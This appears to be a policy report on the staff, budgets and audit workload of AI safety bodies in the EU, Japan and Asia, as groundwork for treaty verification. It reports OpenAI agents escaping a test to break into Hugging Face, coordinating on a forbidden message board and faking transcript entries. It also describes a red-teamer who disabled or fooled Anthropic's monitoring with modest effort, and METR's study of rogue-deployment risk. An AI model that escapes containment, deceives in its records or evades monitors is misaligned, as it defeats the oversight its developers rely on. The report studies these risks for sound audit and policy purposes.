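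FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, will work for the Office for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The sociotechnical project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). Over three years, €9.08 million comes to about €3 million a year, or $3.6 million at the exchange rate Transformer used, which is within the estimated range for the safety unit's salaries. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per post, it would pay for about ten people, adding roughly a quarter to the unit's staff of 38.

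The outside experts come from a small pool. Christoph considers independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models even scarcer than the Office's own staff. SaferAI supplies the Office as one of FAR.AI's partners, but it also criticizes the Office. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, has publicly urged the Commission to use its new powers early. She told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

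### The recruitment record

Pay is one reason for the slow growth. The Office's salaries are good for Brussels but far below those of AI companies, and rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more.

The hiring procedure is another obstacle. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer. The institute, which works to reduce AI risks, helps to fund Transformer's publisher. Applicants for the 2027 posts must register in a separate EU database, pass the EU's selection tests and know a second EU language. Successful applicants get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. If 40 people each stayed for the full six years, the Office would have to replace six or seven of them in an average year.

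Applicants must also be EU citizens, whereas the British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the European AI talent pool is very small, and that many sought-after people move to the United States or cities such as London and Paris.

Within that pool there is pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), an advert for a post in the Office, refers to a list of under-represented member states, so this preference is at least partly in writing. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that a fixed rule existed and suspected an unspoken political wish.

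Two senior posts stayed vacant for at least a year. The safety unit had no permanent head from June 2024 until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant a year later. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had given it to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

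The Office has still attracted some strong researchers. Its safety unit hired Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. At least two people moved the other way in 2025.

In her answer to Müller, Virkkunen cited the existing headcount and help from elsewhere in the EU. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports DG CONNECT, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that, after the summer's AI hacking incidents, Voss said the Commission's enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

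### What the scientific panel adds

The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in summer 2026. Its members advise on which models pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole, and help develop evaluation methods. Their fields include cyberattacks, risk assessment and the measurement of computing power, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), which has two researchers on the panel.

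Besides giving advice, the panel can send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. The Office can then evaluate the model and appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. For an unusual problem, such as a model that seems to help with a rare pathogen, one professor with the right expertise may be more useful than several generalists on the permanent staff.

The 60 experts, however, have research jobs elsewhere, so they cannot be counted as 60 full-time staff. It is unclear how much time they will give. If each gave one eight-hour day a month, the panel would supply 5,760 hours a year, or a little over three full-time equivalents at 1,700 hours each. At four days a month, it would supply between 13 and 14. The Office also could not count on a panel member to drop other work and fly to a data centre at 48 hours' notice.

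### What the staff already do

On 2 August 2026 the Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and AI agents. It can demand documents, access a model's source code to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

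The Office sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked companies, including some of the most advanced developers, about safety, security and outside evaluations. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Office's staff have to read all the replies and decide where to investigate further.

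The Office also has to handle complaints, whistleblower reports, and concerns from firms that build on other companies' models. Since 27 July it has had sole responsibility for AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 people for this centralised enforcement and a test environment for companies. It is unclear whether the 38 posts proposed for 2027 are part of that plan.

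National authorities supervise most other AI systems, so they relieve the Office of some cases but not of the work on frontier models.

Treaty work would fit the Office's mandate, which includes supporting "the development and implementation of international agreements on AI", according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Uuk reports that the EU has also backed a proposal led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. Much of the work under a MIDDLE treaty would be familiar to the Office, since information requests resemble treaty declarations and model evaluations resemble audits.

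The Office's experience would be less useful for checking models during development. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises, it was unclear how far the Office could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A treaty that limited training would have to cover the period before release. A HEAVY treaty would also require counting chips and inspecting data centres, neither of which is among the Office's listed tasks.

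If the safety unit lent a quarter of its staff to treaty work, that would be nine or ten people, including at least five technical staff if they were lent in proportion to their share of the unit. Fewer than 30 people would remain to work on the AI Act. The 2027 recruits would not solve this, because the Commission has reserved those posts for enforcing the Act. The Commission would have to create separate posts for treaty auditors and, unless it changed its rules, fill them from the same small pool of EU citizens.

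## What money and technical staff do the Asian institutes have?

Japan's AI Safety Institute has about 30 people, some of whom also work elsewhere. The EU AI Office has more people in its safety unit alone. Japanese government documents confirm the institute's staff number and show much of its funding. The figures cited for South Korea and Singapore are less well supported. India and China rely on networks of existing institutions, which have no central staff.

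### Japan's staff

The Japanese government set up its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry (METI) and the Digital Agency. The institute had 31 staff in April 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening it, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). The institute's annual report from a week earlier, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), gives about 30. A figure of 23 also circulates, but it matches neither document and may be an older count.

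The 31 include people who also hold posts at IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute, and the annual report's 30 include part-time staff. Neither document gives full-time equivalents (FTE). If ten of the 31 gave the institute half their time and the rest worked full time, it would have 26 FTE. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo, according to Japan AISI's July overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026).

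The number of technical staff is unknown. In March the institute had six teams, for strategy, frameworks, technology, security, standards and practical uses of AI. If staff were split evenly, about ten people would work in the technology and security teams, whose work is closest to a model audit. The July overview instead shows three groups, two of them for evaluation research and safety verification. It gives no staff numbers.

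In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told her ministers to aim for 200 staff at the institute, as in Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap has targets of 60 staff in fiscal 2026 (April 2026 to March 2027) and 100 by fiscal 2028, but no date for 200. If the institute kept growing by 20 people a year after reaching 100 in March 2029, it would reach 200 in 2034.

Most of the new staff might not be technical either. Japan's Cabinet Office says the British institute has 90 experts among more than 200 people. At that ratio, a Japanese institute of 100 would have at most 45 experts.

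### People on loan

Part of the growth is to come from officials on loan. In February 2026 the government began asking ministries to lend the institute 13 officials for one or two years, starting between April and July. The number was still provisional in April.

| Work planned for the secondees | Posts |
|---|---|
| Management, budgets, contracts and hiring | 3 |
| Liaison with foreign institutes | 1 |
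| Safety guidelines for fields such as health and robotics, data quality, certification | 5 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Surveys of how people use AI | 1 |

If all 13 secondees arrived and nobody left, the institute would have 44 people and need to hire 16 more to reach 60. The Cabinet Office says the institute is mainly recruiting researchers for its own posts. The secondees could free those researchers from paperwork, but few secondees would be auditors. The three security posts are the closest to treaty work, and the government expected to fill them with mid-level officials, who would not necessarily be engineers.

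Secondments also make the staff less stable. If the 13 stayed for 18 months on average, the institute would have to replace eight or nine of them each year. A secondee may also appear on the staff lists of both the institute and the home ministry, so adding up staff across Japanese agencies could count the same person twice.

Five public research bodies, including IPA and RIKEN, have partnership agreements with Japan's institute. Their researchers know a good deal about AI safety, but the Cabinet Office says the institute has not been able to direct their work and has mostly used their results. A count of 31 therefore understates the number of people Japan could use, but counting every AI researcher at the five bodies would overstate it by more.

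Comparisons with other countries also need care because staff estimates can differ between sources. The institute's annual report lists about 60 staff at its American counterpart, CAISI, while the Cabinet Office lists about 30, based on information from 2024. The lower figure fits better with CAISI's budget, which would pay for at most 43 posts.

### Japan's money

The institute's funding has risen sharply, but mostly through supplementary budgets, which the government adds during the year. Japan's Cabinet Office lists ¥380 million ($2.5 million) for the institute in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion ($59 million) for strengthening it in the fiscal 2025 one. The dollar figures use the Cabinet Office's rate of about ¥150 to the dollar.

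The larger sum, ¥8.8 billion, is two-thirds of the British institute's budget for 2025/26, but it is not an annual budget. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan for spending supplementary money on the institute, covers January 2026 to March 2027. If all ¥8.8 billion were spent over that period, it would come to about ¥7 billion ($47 million) a year.

Little of the ¥8.8 billion can be for salaries, because it comes to almost $1.9 million each for 31 people and nearly $1 million each even for 60. Under METI's plan, the money goes from the Cabinet Office to METI, then to IPA for the institute, and then to private companies under contract. The companies are to help produce a guide and a testing tool for AI agents, three datasets, a program for evaluating AI and a scheme for certifying it. Some of the money also pays another research body, AIST, to study the safety of robots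 that work alongside people.

These products could help an auditor, but the contractors' engineers do not join the institute's staff. The money also pays for test facilities and computing power, which the institute has lacked.

The institute's regular funding is harder to determine because the budget has no separate line for it. For fiscal 2025, the Japanese Cabinet Office's *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）* lists ¥600 million for all work on AI safety, centred on the institute. For fiscal 2026, the government initially requested what appears to be ¥680 million ($4.5 million) for a project in which the institute and its partners would make AI agents more secure, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*.

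The final budget left little money for that request. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* lists ¥1.1 billion for all AI governance. About ¥800 million of this goes to research on the transparency of generative AI and about ¥100 million to studies under Japan's AI law, which leaves roughly ¥200 million for everything else. The government may have moved the project into the supplementary budget, since METI's plan also covers AI agents and describes its work as brought forward. The Cabinet Office leaves out sums it cannot separate from larger budgets, so IPA's general grant may also pay some of the institute's salaries.

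Japan's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 includes ¥24 billion for AI governance. The Cabinet Office lists strengthening the institute under this heading, but the heading also covers work on false information and help for Southeast Asian governments, so the ¥24 billion is not the institute's budget.

Japan's institute had not yet secured stable funding in April 2026. The governing Liberal Democratic Party had proposed regular grants from the Cabinet Office and METI, and the Cabinet Office planned to study the proposal that spring. Without regular grants, the institute would find it hard to offer permanent jobs to the 69 people it needs to add by March 2029.

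### What Japan's institute can test

According to the Cabinet Office's own assessment, the institute has lacked the people and money to build its own testing tools or evaluate models itself, and has therefore produced only guides for companies. It had also not checked models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer users' political views.

The institute's annual report is more favourable. In September 2025 the institute released a free testing tool, which companies can adapt to their own AI systems. The two accounts are compatible because, according to the Cabinet Office, the institute paid NEC and other companies to develop an automatic testing tool and then published it under its own name. Buying a tool is sensible for a staff of 30, but it does not give them practice in building one.

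The institute's staff have some practical experience. They have taken part in a red-teaming contest in Singapore, and Japan leads work on joint testing in an international network of safety institutes. The network has ten members, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and at least one of its exercises tested models in different languages. An international inspectorate would also need to be able to do this, since a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language.

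Such cooperation also takes time from a small staff. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the American think tank CSIS, warned before the network's first meeting that working together would take members' staff time and perhaps money. The network met five times between November 2024 and February 2026.

Japan plans to build a proper test environment in fiscal 2026 and use it to evaluate models, including whether they can help with chemical and biological weapons. The institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, and the government wants it to test new models from companies with such agreements. The institute would also collect information on AI incidents and share it with the security agencies, which is part of a national authority's work even under a LIGHT treaty. In spring 2026, however, Japan would have had to start almost from scratch on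 the audits that a MIDDLE treaty requires.

### South Korea

South Korea's institute is usually described as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public research body, and as having 30 or more staff, which would make it about as large as Japan's. The OECD's directory entry, *인공지능안전연구소*, does not confirm the host or the staff number, and it gives no budget.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026, provides the legal basis for an AI safety institute. A law like this makes it harder for a later government to close the institute quietly, but it does not set the number of engineers or fund them.

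The best-known Korean sum is the roughly 1.46 trillion won ($1.1 billion) that the science ministry is spending on 13,000 AI chips, which three cloud companies will run for research and industry. The institute might be able to use some of the chips, but the purchase doesn't indicate the size of its budget.

The link with ETRI would also make the figure of 30 staff hard to interpret, because a research body can assign engineers to the institute for one project and then move them to another. If the figure includes everyone who works on such projects, the full-time equivalent is lower than 30. If it includes only people with permanent posts at the institute, ETRI could probably add more at short notice.

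### Singapore

Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that opened in 2022, as its AI safety institute. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief by the think tank CFG, lists the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority as the centre's parent body.

The quoted figure is about S$10 million a year, but CFG confirms only a S$50 million ($37 million) grant in 2022 to set up the centre. Spread over five years, the grant would come to S$10 million a year, which may be where the figure comes from, but CFG doesn't say how long the money was meant to last. It also says outsiders didn't know how much was left when the centre became a safety institute in 2024.

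If the figure of S$10 million a year is right, the centre has about $7.4 million, half of what CAISI had in fiscal 2026 including its loan. That would pay for 21 people at $350,000 per post, although university salaries may well be lower. Not all of the money is for testing advanced AI, because the centre also works on safer ways to design models and on showing people where AI-generated content comes from.

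There is no confirmed staff figure, and a university centre could count its people in several ways. For example, a hypothetical project might have one professor who spends a tenth of her time on it, two full-time researchers, and four doctoral students who each give it half their time. That is seven people but only 4.1 full-time equivalents. All seven may be technical, but none is a civil servant whom the government could send to inspect a company. The researchers may leave when the grant ends, and the students will leave when they finish their degrees.

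The model has advantages for a small state. Japan's Cabinet Office groups Singapore with South Korea and Canada as countries that draw on open-source software and the research community, whereas Britain and the United States build up testing ability inside government. Singapore also started early. According to CFG, it had tried to break through a frontier model's safeguards by 2024.

### India and China

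India's institute is a network of universities and other partner institutions that do the research. There is no confirmed figure for its annual budget or its number of model testers. The international network of safety institutes met at a large AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. India is not one of that network's ten members, so we can't use participation in the joint tests to estimate how many testers it has.

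China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members also keep their own staff and budgets. Three separate numbers would be needed to judge its size:

- the people in the association's own office, if it has any
- the researchers at its members who test advanced models
- the employees of state testing laboratories who do the same work

There is no confirmed figure for any of the three. China's research institutes employ many AI experts, so the missing numbers are not evidence that the country lacks testers. A headcount of the association would be almost useless as a measure of China's technical staff.

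Staff counts for the same network can differ widely depending on who is included. Suppose a network has no central staff and eight member institutions with 200 AI researchers each, and one researcher in twenty spends half the working week testing models for dangerous abilities. A government could report the network's staff as 1,600 researchers, 80 people who test models, 40 full-time equivalents (FTE) of testing, or zero central staff.

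The 40 FTE would be the most useful of these numbers for a treaty, but those staff would not be available for inspections. Their employers would still expect them to teach, publish or build models, and some might have to audit a company that funds their research. A national authority would need agreements setting how many days each institution must provide and who pays for them.

China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. Any technical experts it hired would be international staff, so they would not count toward China's total.

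### The five institutes side by side

Dollar figures for Japan use ¥150 to the dollar.

| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | IPA, a public agency | ETRI (unconfirmed) | Digital Trust Centre, at a university | network of institutions | association of institutions |
| Money per year | no regular figure; one-off sums of ¥380 million ($2.5 million) for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion ($59 million) for fiscal 2025 | unknown | S$10 million (unconfirmed); S$50 million ($37 million) set-up grant in 2022 | unknown | unknown |
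| Requested | apparently ¥680 million ($4.5 million) for fiscal 2026, for a project with partners | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| All staff | 31 in April 2026, including people with other posts | 30 or more (unconfirmed, undated) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Technical staff | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Sources | Japan's Cabinet Office, Japan AISI, METI | OECD, for the legal basis only | CFG, for the grant only | – | – |
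| Unknown | staff in FTE; regular budget; share of money passed to contractors | budget; whether ETRI staff are included | period of the grant; university staff in FTE | testers at member institutions | testers at members and state laboratories |

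## How much work is it to audit a frontier model?

Experts estimated in early 2024 that a thorough audit of one frontier model would take roughly 4 to 36 person-years. Recent audits have used fewer people but have covered less than a treaty would probably require. At a middle figure of 12 person-years per audit, a country whose companies released 15 frontier models a year would need about 180 auditors.

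### The parts of an audit

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effort needed to check a company's governance, training data, model and cybersecurity.

Governance auditors read a company's procedures to see who signs off on a release, which risks the company has identified and what it would do in an emergency. Data auditors ask where the training data came from and whether it raises copyright, privacy or bias problems. Cybersecurity auditors try to break into the company's systems and test how the company responds.

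The checks on the model are more varied. Auditors run benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. They have experts in fields such as biological weapons red-team the model at length. They also use elicitation, which means trying to draw out abilities and tendencies that ordinary use would not show. For example, they test whether the model can copy itself to another computer or deceive its users. Elicitation needs the deepest access because auditors may have to examine or modify the model's inner workings. Human-interaction studies observe how people behave when they use the model, and systemic studies use pilots and simulations to estimate its effects on society.

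Someone then has to judge the evidence, which takes different skills from running tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) had access to unpublished material and concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this claim.

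### Staff for each part

Stein and colleagues sent a worksheet to experts on auditing advanced AI and asked how many people each task would need and for how long. Eleven replied. Three worked at AI companies, three in government teams that audit AI, two at universities and three at non-profits.

The table shows the estimates for an audit one to three years after early 2024, assuming the risks are severe and hard to check. The estimates are for one new model or one major update, such as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The last column converts them into person-months at 4.33 weeks per month.

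| Part | Task | People and time | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Review quality management | 1–3 for 2–8 weeks | 0.5–5.5 |
| | Review risk management | 1–2 for 1–4 weeks | 0.2–1.8 |
| | Judge the evidence | 1 for 1–2 weeks | 0.2–0.5 |
| | Manage the project | 0.5–1 for 2–4 weeks | 0.2–0.9 |
| Data | Document sources and copyright | 1 for 1–4 months | 1–4 |
| | Analyse bias, privacy and coverage | 1 for 1–4 months | 1–4 |
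| | Judge the evidence | 1 for 1–2 weeks | 0.2–0.5 |
| | Manage the project | 0.5–1 for 1 month | 0.5–1 |
| Model | Document training and design | 1–2 for 1 month | 1–2 |
| | Run standard benchmarks | 1–3 for 1 week | 0.2–0.7 |
| | Run benchmarks that need manual prompting | 2–5 for 1 week | 0.5–1.2 |
| | Expert red-teaming | 10–100 for 1 month | 10–100 |
| | Elicitation of abilities and tendencies | 10–100 for 1 month | 10–100 |
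| | Human-interaction studies | 10–100 for 1 month | 10–100 |
| | Systemic studies | 10–100 for 1 month | 10–100 |
| | Judge the evidence | 3–20 for 1 month | 3–20 |
| | Manage the project | 2–5 for 1 month | 2–5 |
| Cybersecurity | Test defences and incident response | 2–5 for 1 month | 2–5 |
| | Judge the evidence | 1–3 for 1 month | 1–3 |
| | Manage the project | 0.5–1 for 1 month | 0.5–1 |

The nine model rows add up to between 47 and 429 person-months, or about 4 to 36 person-years. The four rows with 10 to 100 people account for 40 of the 47 person-months at the low end and 400 of the 429 at the high end. Governance, data and cybersecurity together add only 7 to 27 person-months, plus a week or two for revising documents afterwards. An authority could do most of the governance and cybersecurity work once a year for each company instead of for every model.

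Adding up the ends of the ranges makes the total look more uncertain than it is. Each range is an 80 per cent interval, which usually means a one in ten chance that the true figure is below it and a one in ten chance that it is above. If the four large rows were independent, the chance that all four true figures were below their ranges would be one in 10,000. If each row also followed a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, the 80 per cent interval for the four together would be roughly 90 to 320 person-months, instead of the 40 to 400 that comes from adding the ends. The rows are probably not independent, since a model that is hard to red-team is likely to be hard to test in other ways too, so the right interval is somewhere between the two. A reasonable middle figure for the whole model evaluation is 12 person-years, which is three times the low figure and a third of the high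 one.

### What could change the estimate

The number of auditors needed would depend heavily on how many threats a treaty covers. Stein and colleagues expect some evaluations to need up to a dozen auditors per threat. At that rate, 10 people could cover about one threat and 100 could cover about eight. A treaty covering only cyberattacks and biological weapons might need about 24 people for red-teaming.

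Such a treaty might also omit the human-interaction and systemic studies, which matter more for consumer protection than for limiting dangerous abilities. Without them, the range for one model falls to 27–229 person-months, or about 2–19 person-years.

But the estimate leaves out the development of new tests. Stein and colleagues treat this as a separate step, and their table covers only collecting evidence, judging it and managing the work. In the Institute for Progress's plan for an equipped CAISI, developing tests and standards takes almost twice as many posts as following the field and running tests. An authority can use the same test on many models, so most of this work doesn't have to be repeated for each audit, but there is still a lot of it.

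The figures are also old. In early 2024, human-interaction studies took fewer than five people for a month, so the 10 to 100 in the table was a forecast for 2025 to 2027. The benchmarks that Stein and colleagues list, such as SuperGLUE and TruthfulQA, mostly test short answers. AI agents now work on tasks that would take a person hours or days, and someone has to set up tests of that work and find out why an agent succeeded or failed. A week is probably too little for benchmarks today.

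### Estimates from other regulators

Stein and colleagues also made a top-down estimate from American regulators in other fields. They counted the staff who audit companies or products, divided that number by the industry's yearly revenue, and applied the ratio to an American AI industry worth $25 billion.

| Field | Audit staff | Industry revenue | Staff per $1 billion | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry |
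|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.5 | about 160 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | $0.81 billion | 13.6 | about 340 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.9 | about 720 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | $0.36 billion | 66.7 | about 1,670 |

Stein and colleagues conclude from these and similar cases that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of audit staff. Only 2 people do comparable work at the accounting regulator and 30 at the credit ratings regulator, but private firms do most of the auditing in those fields.

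The nuclear figure is the weakest. Dividing 36 staff by $0.36 billion gives 100 per billion, not 66.7, and the higher ratio would mean 2,500 people for AI. The revenue is also only an estimate of what nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity, and dividing by such a small number makes the ratio very large. The aviation figure is more reliable, but Stein and colleagues had to assume that each office divides its staff evenly among its listed tasks.

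Revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits, as Stein and colleagues admit. If AI revenue rose to $100 billion, the medical-device ratio would give about 650 staff and the aviation ratio about 2,900, even if companies released no more models than before. At 12 person-years per audit, the 160 staff from the medical-device ratio could audit 13 models a year, and the 720 from the aviation ratio could audit 60. Both methods therefore give hundreds of staff if companies release a few dozen frontier models a year.

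### An investigation with three people

Smaller teams have done real audits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI agents carried out during a hacking test called ExploitGym. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total, or 18 person-days on site. METR published the results four weeks after agreeing the terms with OpenAI, so the three would have spent less than three person-months on the investigation even if they had done nothing else.

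The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to read, which about 1,200 agents had exchanged on a message board they were not supposed to have. The investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word). If each transcript had two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one, and reading all 1,300 would take 76 person-years.

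The investigators therefore had AI models do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 per post, that would have paid for another full-time investigator for over a year.

The small team produced a detailed account of the attack, but METR is open about the account's weaknesses. The AI readers' work was hard to check, and their judgement was much worse than that of human researchers. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and didn't learn until their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. An automated search for faked entries in the transcripts found 96 cases but missed those of the agent that had started the message board.

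The investigators also had limited access. They could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received the fuller set only on the last visit. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, and each return visit led METR to expand and revise its report.

The investigation covered seven agreed questions. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticised the reliance on flawed AI tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time", according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

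This was an investigation of one incident, not a full audit of a model. Under a MIDDLE treaty, the authority would have to do both. If an incident takes about three person-months to investigate with heavy use of AI, ten a year would take two or three full-time staff. More careful human reading could require several times as many.

### An assessment of four companies

METR also tried a broader audit. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their most capable internal models. It asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not hide a large one if the company actively investigated.

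According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence on the agents' abilities included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they use agents. For the section on safeguards, one researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the monitoring software. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although they would have caught an AI that had to write down the same plans where the monitors could read them. The researcher found serious weaknesses in that time, but in only part of one company's systems.

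METR has not said how many people worked on the whole report, but its fundraising allows a rough estimate. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, including risk assessment. At $350,000 per post, $5 million pays for 14 people, or between three and four for each of the four companies. If the report drew equally on all three lines of work, the figure would be about 11 per company. These estimates are based on what METR hoped to spend over a year, and it may have spent much less on this report.

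METR thinks that assessing a company at regular intervals is a better way to judge the risk of misbehaving AI than assessing each model at release. A treaty authority could save work by doing the same, since several models from one company share the same monitoring and security. It would also see models that the company uses internally and never sells. However, METR's assessment covered only part of a treaty's likely scope. METR concentrated on agents acting against their developers' wishes and did not assess whether a terrorist could use a model to make a biological weapon.

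### How much certainty a treaty needs

The effort also depends on how sure the auditors have to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and gives the cost of each "with very high uncertainty". The table converts these costs into staff numbers by assuming that all the money is spent on staff, at $350,000 per post. It counts "several million" dollars as $3 million to $5 million.

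| Level | Length | What the auditors can see | Cost | Person-years | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | weeks to a few months | the model's answers and some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | 0.9–1.7 | now |
| 2, moderate | at least months | parts of the model's workings, samples of training records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | 3 or more | early to mid-2026 |
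| 3, high | several years | all models, systems and decisions | several million dollars a year | 9–14 a year | possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | continuous | the same, plus hardware and surprise visits | several million dollars a year | 9–14 a year | possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assume large investments soon after January 2026.

A level 1 audit would detect dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, but the auditors have to trust much of what the company tells them. Level 2 auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether staff follow the written rules, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. That is a serious weakness for a treaty between rivals, because a government might help its companies hide a forbidden model. Only level 4 would provide what Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" confirmation, and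 they considered that level infeasible in January 2026. It would require tamper-proof records from the chips, so much of its cost falls under compute verification.

Level 2 takes about three person-years, close to the low end of Stein and colleagues' estimate. The budget request for CAISI implies a similar figure, about one extra published evaluation a year for every five extra posts. These sources are not fully independent, since Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote both papers and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that carry out audits. They still suggest that 4 person-years is realistic for auditing a cooperative company. A treaty authority that cannot assume cooperation should plan for 12 or more.

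### Computing power

The figures from Stein and colleagues all exclude the cost of running the models, which used to be small. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one project spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, or about $500 for each model on each benchmark. The METR investigation at OpenAI cost ten times as much as that whole project. A single run of GAIA, a demanding benchmark, can cost $2,829 on a frontier model.

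Larger token budgets also changed the results when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on the same hacking tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, with 2.5 million tokens per task the best models had an 80 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length at that success rate rose to about 14 hours. No model completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

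Suppose a treaty banned the release of any model that can reliably complete 8-hour hacking tasks. An authority that allowed a model 2.5 million tokens per task might measure 2 hours and approve it, while one that allowed 50 million would measure 14 hours and stop the release. The treaty would have to specify the token budget to prevent two honest authorities from reaching opposite conclusions about the same model.

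Suppose an authority tests a model on 100 tasks, makes five attempts at each, and pays $5 per million tokens. If every attempt uses its full token budget, the test costs $6,250 with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and $125,000 with 50 million. AISI found that the tokens required rise roughly in line with the time a person would need, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. At that price, a single attempt at a week-long task would cost at least several thousand dollars.

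Evaluators will probably have to keep raising token budgets, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. AISI and the security company Irregular saw this in earlier hacking tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports gains in mathematics and general knowledge too, and recommends that evaluators publish results for a range of token budgets instead of a single score. On a set of health questions, though, the models stopped improving within their usual budgets, and AISI expects less benefit wherever a model cannot check its own work.

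The UK's AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (July 2026). Evaluators can save some money by repeating a test only until the result is precise enough, a method AISI describes as an alternative to fixing the number of attempts in advance.

Using more tokens does not require proportionally more auditors, because the tests run automatically. But longer runs produce longer transcripts, and auditors have to work out from them whether the model really succeeded, failed or cheated.

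### How many models there are to audit

The yearly workload depends on how many new models a treaty counts as frontier models. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best. They also suggest limiting stricter audits to companies that, in the past year, have produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

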